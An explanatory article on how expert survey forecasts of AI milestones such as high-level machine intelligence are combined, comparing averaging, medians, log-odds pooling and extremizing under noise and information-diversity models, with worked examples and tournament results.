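# Information diversity or measurement noise in pooled expert forecasts of AI milestones

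## How AI timeline surveys are run and pooled

In an AI timeline survey, researchers or forecasters estimate when machines will reach some level of ability, or how likely they are to reach it by a given year. Their answers vary widely. In 2023, a group of AI researchers estimated the probability that, within ten years, unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. At least 15% of them answered 0%, and at least 15% answered 50% or more. Readers with a decision to make usually want a single number, which requires a rule for combining many people's probabilities for the same event. Statisticians call this step pooling or aggregation. Any such rule rests on an assumption about why the experts disagree, and different assumptions yield different probabilities from the same answers.

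### The surveys

The longest-running series is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier et al., 2017) reported the first round, which had 352 respondents. The 2023 round was the largest, with 2,778 respondents, and its raw answers are public, so anyone can pool them again using a different rule. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports the newest results, from the 2024 round.

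For that round, AI Impacts wrote to everyone it could reach who had published in the previous year at one of six leading venues, including the conferences NeurIPS and ICML. About 15% of the roughly 20,000 people contacted took part. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methodology, which Grace wrote in 2025, explains that the team tried to avoid hearing only from people with strong views by describing the topic in the invitation just as "the future of AI progress" and by paying respondents. The sample was still somewhat skewed, because researchers who had done their undergraduate degree in Asia responded at 84% of the average rate. As a group they expected high-level AI earlier, so a representative sample would probably have given somewhat earlier dates. A bigger limitation is that the respondents are experts in AI research but have no particular record as forecasters. Grace advises treating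 the results as rough estimates.

The headline dates come from questions about two milestones. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives when machines, without human help, can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Full automation of labor (FAOL) arrives when, for any occupation, people could build a machine that does the job better and more cheaply than human workers. Both definitions concern feasibility, not adoption. AI Impacts assigned questions at random to keep the survey short, and 1,714 people answered the HLMI question while 774 answered the FAOL question.

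Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. Half are asked how many years it will take for the chance of a milestone to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. For HLMI, the median answers were 5, 20 and 50 years. The other half are asked for the probability at fixed horizons, which for HLMI were 10, 20 and 40 years. As Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues describe in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), the analysts then fit a gamma distribution, a family of smooth curves with two adjustable parameters, to each person's three points. The distribution's cumulative curve rises from 0 towards 1 over time, and its height at any year is that person's implied probability that the milestone will have arrived by then. These curves let the analysts combine the two halves of the sample, who answered in different units. They take the mean height of all the curves at each year and report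 the year in which this average reaches 50% as the headline forecast.

In the 2023 survey, the average forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. For FAOL, the corresponding dates were 2037 and 2116. The 2022 survey had put the 50% dates at 2060 for HLMI and 2164 for FAOL. People tend to repeat the 2047 date. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, still gives it as the median of the latest large expert survey, alongside prediction markets and models based on computing power whose central estimates fall in the 2030s.

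Two other projects collect forecasts differently. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes LEAP, a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute began that year. LEAP surveys computer scientists, economists, technologists and members of the public every month, which lets researchers track how forecasts change as AI does. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) of 2022, experts exchanged arguments and forecasts with superforecasters, people with a record of accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments. This lets researchers see whether people who disagree move closer after hearing each other's reasons.

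### The pooling rules

*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024), a reanalysis of the 2023 ESPAI, compares a hypothetical pair of experts who put the probability of an event at 1% and 10% with a pair who put it at 0.1% and 10%.

The arithmetic mean adds the probabilities and divides by the number of experts. It is 5.5% for the first pair (10% and 1%) and 5.05% for the second (10% and 0.1%), so it barely changes when one expert's probability falls to a tenth of what it was.

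The median is the middle answer. With only two answers, it equals the mean, but with three the two can differ. If three experts answer 1%, 10% and 40%, the median is 10% and the mean is 17%. The median stays at 10% however far the lowest answer falls.

To take the geometric mean of odds, one converts each probability p into odds, p/(1−p), so that 1% becomes 1 to 99 and 10% becomes 1 to 9. For n people, one then multiplies the odds together, takes the nth root, and converts the result back into a probability. Adamczewski's first pair gives about 3.2% and the second about 1.0%, a threefold difference, although their arithmetic means are almost the same.

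| Answers | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, 10% | 5.5% | 5.5% | 3.2% |
| 0.1%, 10% | 5.05% | 5.05% | 1.0% |
| 1%, 10%, 40% | 17.0% | 10% | 8.3% |
| 0.1%, 10%, 40% | 16.7% | 10% | 4.0% |

The geometric mean of the odds is simpler to calculate using log odds, the logarithm of p/(1−p), because it then becomes an ordinary mean. With natural logarithms, a probability of 50% becomes 0, 10% becomes −2.2, 1% becomes −4.6 and 0.1% becomes −6.9. This scale spreads out probabilities near 0 and 1. The step from 1% to 0.1% is about as long as the step from 10% to 1%, whereas on the ordinary scale it is only a tenth as long. The spreading is an advantage only if a person who writes 0.1% has grounds for a claim ten times stronger than 1%.

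Extremizing is a further adjustment, which one applies after pooling. It moves the pooled probability away from a baseline, the probability that a forecaster with no specific evidence would give. If m is the average log odds of the group and b the log odds of the baseline, a common form is

extremized log odds = b + a × (m − b), with a greater than 1.

The first pair pools to 3.2%. With a set to 1.5, the usual baseline of 50% lowers that figure to about 0.6%. A baseline of 1% raises it to nearly 6%, because 3.2% is above the baseline and the experts' evidence therefore counts in favor of the event. For rare or unprecedented events, the choice of baseline can thus matter more than the choice of a.

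Calibration and the Brier score help to judge, after the fact, whether a rule did well. A forecaster is calibrated if events given a probability of p happen a fraction p of the time, so that it rains on about 30% of the days for which they said 30%. Calibration alone is a weak requirement, because someone who says 30% every morning in a place where it rains on 30% of days is perfectly calibrated without distinguishing rainy days from dry ones. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Over the long run, the forecaster who always says 30% scores 0.21, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25.

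A single outcome gives little evidence about which pooling rule is more accurate. If the event in the first pair does not happen, the mean of 5.5% scores 0.003 and the geometric mean of odds scores 0.001. If it does happen, the scores are about 0.89 and 0.94. Only a long run of resolved forecasts can show which rule is more accurate, and the HLMI question will resolve just once.

### What the choice of rule does to the 2023 survey

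Adamczewski pooled the 2023 answers again. They can be pooled by averaging the probabilities given for each year or the years given for each probability. Averaging years fails because a few extremely distant dates can dominate the mean, and no one can offset them by giving a date in the past. For the time until full automation of labor (FAOL) becomes 50% likely, the mean answer was about 784,000 years and the median was 70.

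The geometric mean of odds has a different problem, because many respondents gave a probability of exactly 0% or 100%. An answer of 0% has odds of zero, so a single one makes the whole product zero and pulls the pooled probability to 0%, whatever everyone else answered. A single answer of 100% has infinite odds and forces the pooled probability to 100%. If the group contains both, the result is undefined. These answers are too common to discard as typing errors, since the median response for FAOL within ten years was 0%. The fitted curves add to the problem, because at nearly every year some of them are so close to 0 or 1 that a computer rounds them to exactly 0 or 1.

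One way around this is to clip, or winsorize, the answers by raising those below some floor to the floor and lowering those above a matching ceiling to the ceiling. The geometric mean of odds then exists, but it depends heavily on the analyst's choice of floor, so Adamczewski declined to use it for a headline. He used it as a diagnostic instead, varying the floor to find where the clipped geometric mean came closest to the ordinary mean that Grace and her coauthors had published. For both HLMI and FAOL, the closest match came with a floor of roughly 10% and a ceiling of roughly 90%. Averaging the probabilities in this survey thus had about the same effect as clipping the answers at 10% and 90% and then taking the geometric mean of odds.

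Adamczewski compared the curves by eye, and the match need not hold for other sets of answers. For example, clipping the pair 1% and 10% at 10% would give a pool of 10%, well above the mean of 5.5%. Still, the match indicates how much the mean leaves out. Adamczewski considers this an extreme amount of clipping. Half the respondents were asked for the years at which the chance would be 10% and 90%, so he finds it strange to treat anything beyond those levels as too extreme to trust.

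That left the mean and the median of probabilities. For HLMI, FAOL and each of the four individual occupations in the survey, the median curve starts below the mean curve and later rises above it. In the early years most respondents give low probabilities, and the minority who give high ones raise the mean but not the median. In the late years most respondents are nearly certain that the milestone will have been reached, and a minority of doubters keeps the mean lower. The median curve is therefore steeper, which implies less uncertainty about when the milestone will be reached.

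The effect is strongest for FAOL. For 2040 and 2060, a large majority of the individual curves are close to 0. By 2080 and 2100, they have split into two clusters, one near 0 and one near 1, with few in between. The mean is then a probability that almost nobody gave. The median is little better, because it can jump from one cluster to the other when a few people change their minds.

Adamczewski's own headline estimate uses the median and merges HLMI and FAOL into a single question, weighted equally. He argues that the two definitions describe nearly the same event, and that publishing them separately invites readers to pick the date they prefer. He found seven articles that cited either 2023 result, and six of them gave only HLMI.

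| Curve | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI and FAOL merged, median (Adamczewski) | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |
| HLMI alone, mean (published method) | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL alone, mean (published method) | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |

The FAOL date of 2110 is the one in Adamczewski's comparison; the published paper has 2116.

In Adamczewski's summary, full automation has a 20% chance of being feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103, whereas the best-known figure from the same survey is a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047. When he kept the two questions separate and applied his preferred settings to each, the 50% dates were very close to the published ones. The shift in the 50% date from 2047 to 2073 therefore comes mostly from merging the questions. Using the median mainly affects the two ends of the curve, where it narrows the range of uncertainty.

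He rated his confidence that the median improves on the mean as "very low", and chose it because it gives the same curve whether one pools probabilities or years. He had high confidence in replacing the gamma curves, which have too few parameters to pass through three points. One respondent had put 90% on a date to which the fitted curve assigned 99.98%. Yet correcting all the fits barely changed the pooled result. The choice of pooling rule makes a large difference, but analysts cannot determine the right rule from the survey data alone.

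### The spread of answers

The change about which Adamczewski was most confident was to show how far apart the respondents are. For automation by 2048, the middle half of his merged sample ranges from 1% to 60%. For 2103 it ranges from 25% to 100%. The raw HLMI answers, before any curve fitting, look like this for the half of the sample who received fixed horizons:

| Horizon | 15th percentile | Median | Mean | 85th percentile |
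|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 0% | 10% | 18.3% | 50% |
| 20 years | 4% | 30% | 34.7% | 75% |
| 40 years | 10% | 50% | 54.6% | 95% |

The charts in the published paper can make a casual reader think the respondents largely agreed. They show a narrow 95% band around the average curve, which measures how precisely a sample of this size estimates the average. A band wide enough to hold 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the whole chart. The respondents may not have known how divided they were. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), the preprint of the 2023 results, reports that 671 of them judged how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the timing of HLMI. Only 10% answered "A lot", and 44% answered "Not much".

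Some of the width comes from differences in how the survey asked its questions. There are two rival explanations for the rest, and they lead to different recommendations.

Under the measurement-noise model, the experts all look at much the same papers, benchmark results, and products. They differ in how they turn this evidence into a number, which is hard to do and which few of them have practiced. One person's 5% and another's 20% are both unreliable estimates of a single underlying probability. If the errors are as likely to be too high as too low, they cancel in a large group, and the average is the best estimate.

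The second explanation, the information-diversity model, is that experts disagree because they know different things. One has seen how slowly robots learn to handle objects, another has watched a research team automate half its own work, and a third follows the supply of chips. Suppose three people each have a separate reason to think a milestone is unlikely by 2040, and all say 10%. Someone who knew all three reasons would give a probability below 10%. The average of their answers is still 10% because averaging doesn't combine their reasons, so the pooled probability should usually be more extreme than the average.

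The two accounts differ most in how they treat extreme answers, which the mean plays down. If disagreement is noise, a forecast of 0.1% is probably a slip or overconfidence, and it is sensible to limit its influence. But if forecasters disagree because they know different things, that forecast may come from the only person who has seen decisive evidence, and clipping it to 10% discards that information. Adamczewski finds the geometric mean of odds attractive in theory because it is sensitive to extreme answers, but advisable only if one can take those answers at face value.

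In the 2023 data, Grace and colleagues found that respondents whose undergraduate education was in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else. Neither information diversity nor measurement noise easily explains this gap. Independent random errors would not differ systematically by region, and it is not obvious what evidence about the future of AI an undergraduate degree in Asia would supply that researchers elsewhere who publish at the same conferences lack.

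## What each model of disagreement says the pooled probability should be

Two identical forecasts can call for different pooled answers. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, illustrate this with a basket that holds one fair coin and one two-headed coin. Someone flips a coin picked at random, and it lands heads. A two-headed coin is twice as likely to land heads as a fair one, so the odds that the coin is two-headed rise from even to 2 to 1, which is a probability of 2/3.

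Suppose two forecasters each report 2/3. If they watched the same flip, the second report adds no information, and the pooled probability should stay at 2/3, which is what any kind of average gives. If they watched separate flips of the same coin, the second heads doubles the odds again, from 2:1 to 4:1, and the pooled probability should be 4/5, which is what squaring the odds gives. The forecasts are the same in both cases, so no rule that uses only the forecasts can be right in both.

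### The measurement-noise model

The usual argument for averaging comes from measurement. INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning*, a plain-language article on pooling, gives the example of measuring a book several times with a ruler. Some results are slightly too high and others slightly too low, and the true height lies near the middle.

In the forecasting version, the true height becomes a true probability θ (theta), which an ideal forecaster would report. Each real forecaster reports it with some error. Satopää, Jensen and colleagues (2015), in *Partial Information Framework*, write a common form of the model as

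log odds of forecast j = log odds of θ + error j.

The errors are independent draws from a bell curve centered on zero, with the same width for everyone. Averaging N forecasts in log odds divides the typical error by √N. If θ is 50% and each person's typical error is 1 unit of log odds, about two-thirds of individual forecasts will fall between 27% and 73%. The average of 100 such forecasts will fall between 47.5% and 52.5% about two-thirds of the time.

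If disagreement is noise, the best pooled estimate depends on the scale on which the errors average out. Here they average out in log odds, so the best estimate is the geometric mean of odds. If they averaged out in probability, it would be the arithmetic mean of the probabilities. For experts who say 1% and 10%, the first method gives 3.2% and the second gives 5.5%.

Satopää and colleagues find the measurement-noise model implausible. It assumes that a one-off event has a true probability and that forecasters perceive it with independent errors, as if they all applied one procedure to the same data and made many small mistakes. For AI timelines, the assumption that the mistakes are small is more plausible than the assumption that they are independent, because researchers who read the same papers and talk to one another probably make mistakes with common causes.

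*Combining probability forecasts* (Ranjan and Gneiting, 2010) proves that any weighted average of distinct, calibrated forecasts is uncalibrated, unless one forecast gets all the weight. The average also lacks sharpness, meaning it stays too close to the baseline.

The coins show how this happens. Suppose two forecasters each watch a separate flip of the same coin. A forecaster who sees heads gives a probability of 2/3 that the coin is two-headed, and one who sees tails gives 0, because a two-headed coin cannot land tails. Both are calibrated, because over many rounds two-thirds of the coins to which they give 2/3 are two-headed. Their average is 2/3 after two heads, 1/3 after one head and one tail, and 0 after two tails. But four-fifths of the coins are two-headed when the average is 2/3, and none are when it is 1/3, so the average is too close to 1/2 in both cases.

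Satopää's *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* extends the result beyond the arithmetic mean. If the forecasters are calibrated, a rule that always gives a value strictly between the lowest and highest forecasts when they differ cannot in practice use all of the forecasters' information. Under some mild conditions, this remains true when random errors centered on zero are added to the forecasts.

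These theorems do not refute the measurement-noise model, because they assume that individuals are calibrated (or, with added errors, that the judgments underneath the noise are), and under the simple noise model individuals are not calibrated. Someone who perceives θ with a large error will sometimes say 95% about an event whose true probability is 80%, so events to which that person gives 95% will typically happen less than 95% of the time. The two models therefore have opposite implications for individual calibration, which researchers can check once outcomes are known. Under measurement noise, individual forecasts are too extreme and averaging tempers them, whereas under information diversity, individual forecasts are right for what each person knows and the average is too cautious.

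Satopää and colleagues show that a forecast is calibrated if and only if it is the correct probability given some body of evidence. So two calibrated forecasters who disagree must be using different evidence, even if both had access to the same evidence. They apply the information-diversity model to students who guessed people's weights from the same photographs, reasoning that each student may have relied on different parts of the picture.

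INSEAD Knowledge draws the opposite conclusion from a similar case. At a livestock show in 1906, nearly 800 people guessed the weight of an ox, and their average of 1,197 pounds was one pound off. According to the article, plain averaging was correct because everyone had equal access to the ox and so used the same information. It is hard to see why people looking at a photograph would have diverse information if people looking at an ox do not. Knowing that AI experts have read the same papers is therefore not enough to decide which model fits them. How they use what they have read and whether their individual forecasts are calibrated matter more.

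### Why extremizing can help even if everyone has the same evidence

If moving the average towards 0 or 1 makes it more accurate, that looks like proof of information diversity. Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, show that noise can have the same effect. They replace a pooled probability p with

p^a / (p^a + (1 − p)^a).

This is extremizing from a baseline of 50%. It raises the odds to the power a, so setting a to 2 squares them.

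In a forecasting tournament on international events, Baron and colleagues found that values of a above 1 improved the average forecast. The first reason they gave was the limited room at the ends of the probability scale. Suppose three forecasters have the same evidence, which supports a probability of 90%, or odds of 9 to 1. One reports 90%, another overstates the odds ninefold and reports 98.8%, and the third understates them ninefold and reports 50%. The two errors are equal and opposite in log odds, but the low forecast is much further from 90% in probability, so the mean is only about 80%. Raising the odds of the mean to the power 1.6 brings it back to about 90%. Extremizing therefore helps here even though all three forecasters have the same evidence. The median and the geometric mean of odds are both exactly 90% and need no correction.

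Baron and colleagues were puzzled that extremizing improved the median as well. Their explanation is that forecasters hold back because they know they are missing something. A person with one strong piece of evidence may think that it would justify a very high probability on its own, but that evidence they haven't seen could point the other way, so they report something closer to 50%. This is sensible for an individual and may well improve their calibration. But a group may together hold much of what each member is missing, and then the typical answer is too cautious for the group. If everyone multiplies their log odds by a fraction c, setting a to 1/c reverses this. For example, if the group's combined evidence supports odds of 81 to 1 and everyone halves their log odds, they all report 90%, and squaring the odds restores 98.8%.

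Comparing the mean with the median can help separate the two causes. Baron and colleagues looked for the best value of a on 80 questions with two possible outcomes. For each question, they split the forecasters in half by self-rated expertise.

| Self-rated expertise | Best a for the mean | Best a for the median |
|---|---|---|
| Higher | 2.43 | 1.78 |
| Lower | 3.08 | 2.34 |

If noise were the only problem, the best a for the median would be about 1. It was well above 1 in both groups, though lower among the self-rated experts, who presumably felt they were missing less information. The higher values for the mean suggest there was noise too.

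Even the result for the median does not prove that forecasters held different evidence. Baron and colleagues point out that the effect would look much the same if the available information leaned, on the whole, away from what then happened. They also report cases in which the best a was below 1, presumably because the forecasts were already much too extreme. That could easily be true of AI surveys, in which many answers are exactly 0% or 100%. Bias, noise and differences in information can also occur together, and *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2022) uses a model with all three.

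### The information-diversity model

Calculating how far to extremize requires a model of which forecasters have which evidence. The Gaussian partial information model, from Satopää and colleagues, treats the evidence about an event as a pool of tiny particles, each counting for or against it. The event happens if the particles' total is positive. With very many independent particles, the total follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) centered on zero, so the baseline probability is 50%. If the pool has size 1 and its total has variance 1, the total for any part of the pool has a variance equal to that part's size.

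Each forecaster uses a share δ (delta) of the pool and sees only the sum of the particles in it, x. The rest of the pool has size 1 − δ and is as likely to add to x as to subtract from it. The event happens unless the rest outweighs x in the opposite direction, so the forecaster should report

p = Φ(x / √(1 − δ)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Running Φ backwards converts a probability into its probit. The probit of 50% is 0, that of 70% is 0.52 and that of 95% is 1.64, while 5% has a probit of −1.64. Like log odds, probits spread out the probabilities near 0 and 1.

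In the information-diversity model, someone with little evidence stays close to 50%. If δ is 0.1, about two-thirds of a person's forecasts fall between 37% and 63%. If δ is 0.5, a forecast is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0% to 100%. The more people know, the more extreme their forecasts are and the more those forecasts vary from event to event, whereas in the measurement-noise model greater variation means greater error.

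The next quantity is the overlap λ (lambda), the share of one forecaster's evidence that another also uses. Suppose N forecasters all have the same δ, and every pair has the same λ. The pooler can work backwards from each reported probability to the x behind it, and then needs the best estimate of the total. Simply adding up the x values would count shared evidence several times. To correct for this, the pooler divides the sum by (N − 1)λ + 1. That is the right divisor because each x has a covariance of δ with the true total, but a covariance of δ × ((N − 1)λ + 1) with the sum of all the x values. The best estimate of the total is therefore the average x multiplied by

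γ = N / ((N − 1)λ + 1).

One can read γ (gamma) as the effective number of separate forecasters. It equals N if they share nothing and 1 if they share everything. Together, the forecasts reveal a share γδ of the evidence and leave 1 − γδ unknown. Converting back to probabilities gives

pooled probit = average probit × γ√(1 − δ) / √(1 − γδ).

The multiplier is the extremizing factor on the probit scale. It is 1 when λ is 1 and grows as the overlap falls. Here is what it does to an average forecast of 70% when each forecaster uses a tenth of the evidence:

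| Overlap λ | 5 forecasters | 50 forecasters | 2,000 forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 0.8 | 74% | 75% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 82% | 86% | 87% |
| 0 | over 99.9% | impossible | impossible |

For example, with five forecasters and an overlap of 0.5, γ is 5/3 and the extremizing factor is 1.73. Multiplying the average probit of 0.52 by this factor gives 0.91, which corresponds to a probability of 82%.

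Group size makes little difference once forecasters' evidence overlaps a fair amount. Going from five forecasters to 2,000 at λ = 0.5 raises the answer only from 82% to 87%, because γ cannot exceed 1/λ. If each of the 2,000 has read a random half of the same fifth of the evidence, any two share about half of what they have read, and the whole group knows only that fifth, however many people join. The 2014 paper sets a tighter limit on λ that would exclude this case, but that limit suits groups whose overlap is one core of evidence known to everyone. The 2015 follow-up by Satopää and colleagues requires only that γδ not exceed 1. The bottom row violates even this condition for the larger groups, since at most ten people can each hold a separate tenth of the evidence.

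The figure of over 99.9% is unrealistic because it requires five people with separate and fairly weak evidence to average 70%. Under the model, five such people would average at least that far from 50%, in either direction, in only about one in 2,300 events. A real group that averages 70% probably shares more evidence or knows more. Knowing more also changes the pooled probability. With five forecasters and an overlap of 0.5, raising δ from 0.1 to 0.5 increases the pooled probability from 82% to 93%.

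Satopää and colleagues also prove a result that does not require all forecasters to have the same δ and λ. Whenever forecasters hold different evidence, moving the average probit slightly outwards is more likely than not to bring the pooled forecast closer to the probability that someone with all their evidence would give. In a particular case, though, the combined evidence may justify a forecast closer to 50% than the average, or even one on the other side of 50%.

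Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, give an example in which the correct pooled probability is closer to the baseline than the average is. Two experts estimate the chance that the next borrower will default on a loan. Both start by treating all default rates as equally likely, so the baseline is 50%. Each sees one past loan privately, and both see a third. An expert who has seen d defaults among n loans should give a probability of (d + 1)/(n + 2). One expert has seen two defaults and says 75%. The other has seen one default and one repaid loan, and says 50%. The pooler can infer that the shared loan defaulted and that the second expert's private loan did not. With two defaults among three loans, the pooled probability should be 60%. The average is 62.5%, which is too high because it counts the shared default twice.

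A single λ is also a drastic simplification. *Robust forecast aggregation via additional queries* (2025) models each piece of evidence as held by a particular subset of the experts. There are 2^n such subsets for n experts, or 1,024 for ten. Ordinary survey answers provide very little information about evidence held only by, say, three particular respondents.

In some cases, no formula can recover the experts' combined information from their forecasts alone. *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2021) describes two experts who each see a random bit, 0 or 1, when the outcome depends on whether the bits differ. Each expert alone can only say 50%, although together they could be certain. Extremizing does nothing, since both forecasts are already at the baseline. *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (Chen, Peng and Tang, 2026) shows that, for a pooler who knows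 nothing about how two experts' evidence is related, the rule with the best worst-case guarantee is to ignore both forecasts and always answer 50%. Its expected squared error can exceed that of an all-knowing pooler by as much as 0.25. If the experts' evidence is independent given the outcome, a rule based on their log odds cuts this worst-case gap to about 0.026. Pooling therefore relies on some assumption about how the experts' evidence is related.

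### What extremizing does to a timeline

Squaring the odds along the published HLMI curve from the 2023 ESPAI has the following effect:

| Date | Average forecast | Odds | Odds squared | Extremized forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2031 | 20% | 1 to 4 | 1 to 16 | 6% |
| 2047 | 50% | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 2110 | 80% | 4 to 1 | 16 to 1 | 94% |

The median year stays at 2047, but the tails shrink. The chance of HLMI by 2031, which matters to anyone preparing for an early arrival, falls by more than two-thirds, from one in five to one in seventeen. The chance that HLMI takes until after 2110 falls by the same amount. The new curve reaches 20% and 80% at the dates when the old curve reached 33% and 67%.

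Squaring the odds is roughly right under the particle model for a very large group in which each person uses a small part of the evidence, half of which any other person also uses. Part of the adjustment could also correct for noise, since averaging noisy probabilities flattens a curve by pulling both ends towards 50%. This may be one reason the survey's median curve is steeper than its mean curve. However, an analyst who already uses the median can't also cite noise as a reason to square the odds.

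A deeper problem with applying this formula at every date is that it uses 50% as the baseline for 2031, 2047 and 2110 alike. That makes no sense as a belief about when HLMI will arrive, because someone who gave 50% for every date would have to think there is a 50% chance that HLMI already exists and a 50% chance that it will never arrive. A sensible baseline has to rise over time, and it need not reach 50% in 2047.

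### Which baseline to move away from

Satopää and colleagues set the baseline at 50% because it was simple and seemed the least informative choice. Lichtendahl and colleagues instead define extremizing as moving the pooled forecast further from whatever baseline applies, while keeping it on the same side of that baseline as the average forecast. It rains on about 10% of days in Phoenix, Arizona, so a 40% forecast of rain there is more extreme than a 30% forecast, even though it is closer to 50%.

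The baseline enters the calculation because every forecast already contains it. Each of k forecasters starts from the baseline and adjusts it in the light of their own evidence. Adding up their log odds counts the baseline k times, so the pooler has to take k − 1 copies out again. Where m is the average log odds and b the log odds of the baseline, this gives

pooled log odds = (sum of the k log odds) − (k − 1) × b = b + k × (m − b).

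This version applies when the forecasters' evidence is entirely separate. If it partly overlaps, a smaller multiplier, a, replaces k. In the coin example, b is 0 and k is 2, so two forecasts of 2/3 become 4/5.

In Satopää's example, two doctors assess the same patient, one using only an MRI scan and the other only a blood test. Each gives a 90% probability that the patient is healthy, and Satopää concludes that the pooled probability should be higher than 90%. If half of such patients are healthy, the formula gives 98.8%. But if 95% of them are healthy, a doctor who says 90% has seen mildly bad news, and the formula gives 81%. Satopää's conclusion holds because both tests in the example showed no sign of illness, which implies a baseline below 90%. The pooler could not tell from the two probabilities alone whether the baseline was above or below 90%.

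The same question arises when experts estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe. Suppose their average, taken in log odds, is 5%, and the analyst sets a to 2:

| Baseline | Pooled probability |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.3% |
| 10% | 2.4% |
| 5% | 5% |
| 1% | 22% |
| 0.1% | 73% |

The experts' answers count as strong evidence against a catastrophe if the baseline is the conventional 50%, but as reasons for concern if it is 1%. The baseline has a similar effect in the Gaussian model, which Satopää and colleagues extend to baselines other than 50% by requiring the total evidence to exceed a threshold other than zero. For five forecasters with δ = 0.1 and λ = 0.5, an average of 5% then becomes 0.2% with a baseline of 50% and 12.5% with a baseline of 1%.

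For a rare event, the two reasons for extremizing can also require opposite adjustments. Noise inflates the arithmetic mean of small probabilities because a forecast near 5%, for example, has more room to err upward than downward. Correcting for noise therefore lowers the estimate whatever the baseline is, but correcting for missing information moves the estimate away from the baseline, which raises it if it is already above the baseline. An analyst who picks a value for a and extremizes away from 50% assumes that both corrections lower the estimate.

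So far, all the forecasters have started from the same baseline. Satopää and colleagues call this a substantive assumption, and it may well not hold for researchers who study AI risk. Two experts might both say 5% after starting from different baselines. If one started at 1% and saw evidence that multiplied the odds by about five, while the other started at 20% and saw evidence that divided the odds by almost five, their evidence nearly cancels out. The pooler then has little reason to move far from their own baseline, but a formula with a single baseline would treat the two answers as agreement and extremize them.

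For recurring questions, past outcomes can supply a baseline. In *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, Sevilla (2021) got better scores on 899 resolved questions from the forecasting website Metaculus by moving forecasts away from 36%, the share that had resolved positively, than by moving them away from 50%. No such record exists for human-level AI or for an AI catastrophe.

In a comment on Sevilla's post, Alex Mennen suggested two other possible baselines, an earlier forecast on the same question and the answers of people who are trained in calibration but know little about the subject. For AI timelines, the 2022 ESPAI could serve as the earlier forecast for the 2023 survey. The average 50% date for HLMI moved from 2060 to 2047 between the two, so the probability of HLMI by 2047 was higher in the 2023 survey. Extremizing from the 2022 baseline would raise that probability further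 and make the median year earlier, whereas a fixed baseline of 50% would leave the median year unchanged.

A pooler who has no baseline can do little better than averaging the forecasts, even if all the disagreement comes from differences in information. In an example with the structure that Neyman and Roughgarden use, five analysts forecast a company's total sales from five shops. Each knows the sales of a different shop and assumes the other four have average sales. All five forecast 510. If the average shop sells 100, each analyst must have seen sales of 110, and the true total is 550. If the average is 102, each saw 102, and the total is 510. If it is 104, each saw 94, and the total is 470. The analysts know which average applies, but a pooler who sees only their forecasts has no reason to adjust them up rather than down.

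Neyman and Roughgarden quantify this for a broad class of cases in which each extra expert adds less new information than the one before. They score a pooling rule by its guaranteed worst-case improvement over the baseline forecast, as a share of the improvement that someone with all the experts' evidence could achieve. With five experts, picking one at random guarantees 20% and averaging guarantees 34%. No rule that uses only the forecasts can guarantee more than 36%. A pooler who also knows the baseline can guarantee 41% by moving the average away from it by a factor that approaches √3 (about 1.73) as the group grows. These results concern estimates of quantities such as economic growth, and Sevilla used a separate argument to apply them to log odds. For an AI catastrophe, where experts may disagree about the baseline, the results give a reason to stay close to the average that does not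 depend on treating disagreement as noise.

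## Tests of the two models on forecasts of world events

The best data for comparing the two models come from a forecasting tournament sponsored from 2011 to 2015 by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. It posed 100 to 150 questions a year about international affairs, such as whether France would withdraw at least 500 troops from Mali before 10 April 2013. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, recruited thousands of forecasters, told them it would judge them by the Brier score, and posted leaderboards. After each year it moved roughly the top 2% into an elite group, the superforecasters. Since the outcomes are known and the data are public, researchers can test how well any rule for pooling the forecasts would have done.

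### Pools that assume information diversity

In their 2014 paper, Satopää and colleagues tested the information-diversity model on forecasts of 123 events by 44 superforecasters from the tournament's second year. About 24 people forecast each event, and 23 of the events happened. The pooling method handled each event separately and used no outcomes. It estimated how much evidence people had from how far their forecasts were from 50%, and how much of it they shared from how similar their forecasts were.

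| Pool | Brier score | Calibration error (lower is better) | Resolution (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.132 | 0.026 | 0.045 |
| Average log odds | 0.128 | 0.025 | 0.048 |
| Average probit | 0.128 | 0.023 | 0.047 |
| Information diversity | 0.123 | 0.020 | 0.049 |

Resolution measures how well a pool separates events that happen from events that don't. Always forecasting 19%, the share of events that happened, would have scored 0.152.

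The information-diversity pool did best, but its mean squared error was only 0.005 lower than that of the two better averages. Over 123 events, that is a total lead of about 0.6. Suppose this pool gave 97% where the average log odds gave 90%. If such an event had failed to happen instead of happening, the lead would have shrunk by 0.14, so five reversals would have erased it. Satopää and colleagues give no margin of error for the gap. They say they wanted to demonstrate the method on a simple example, not to evaluate it thoroughly.

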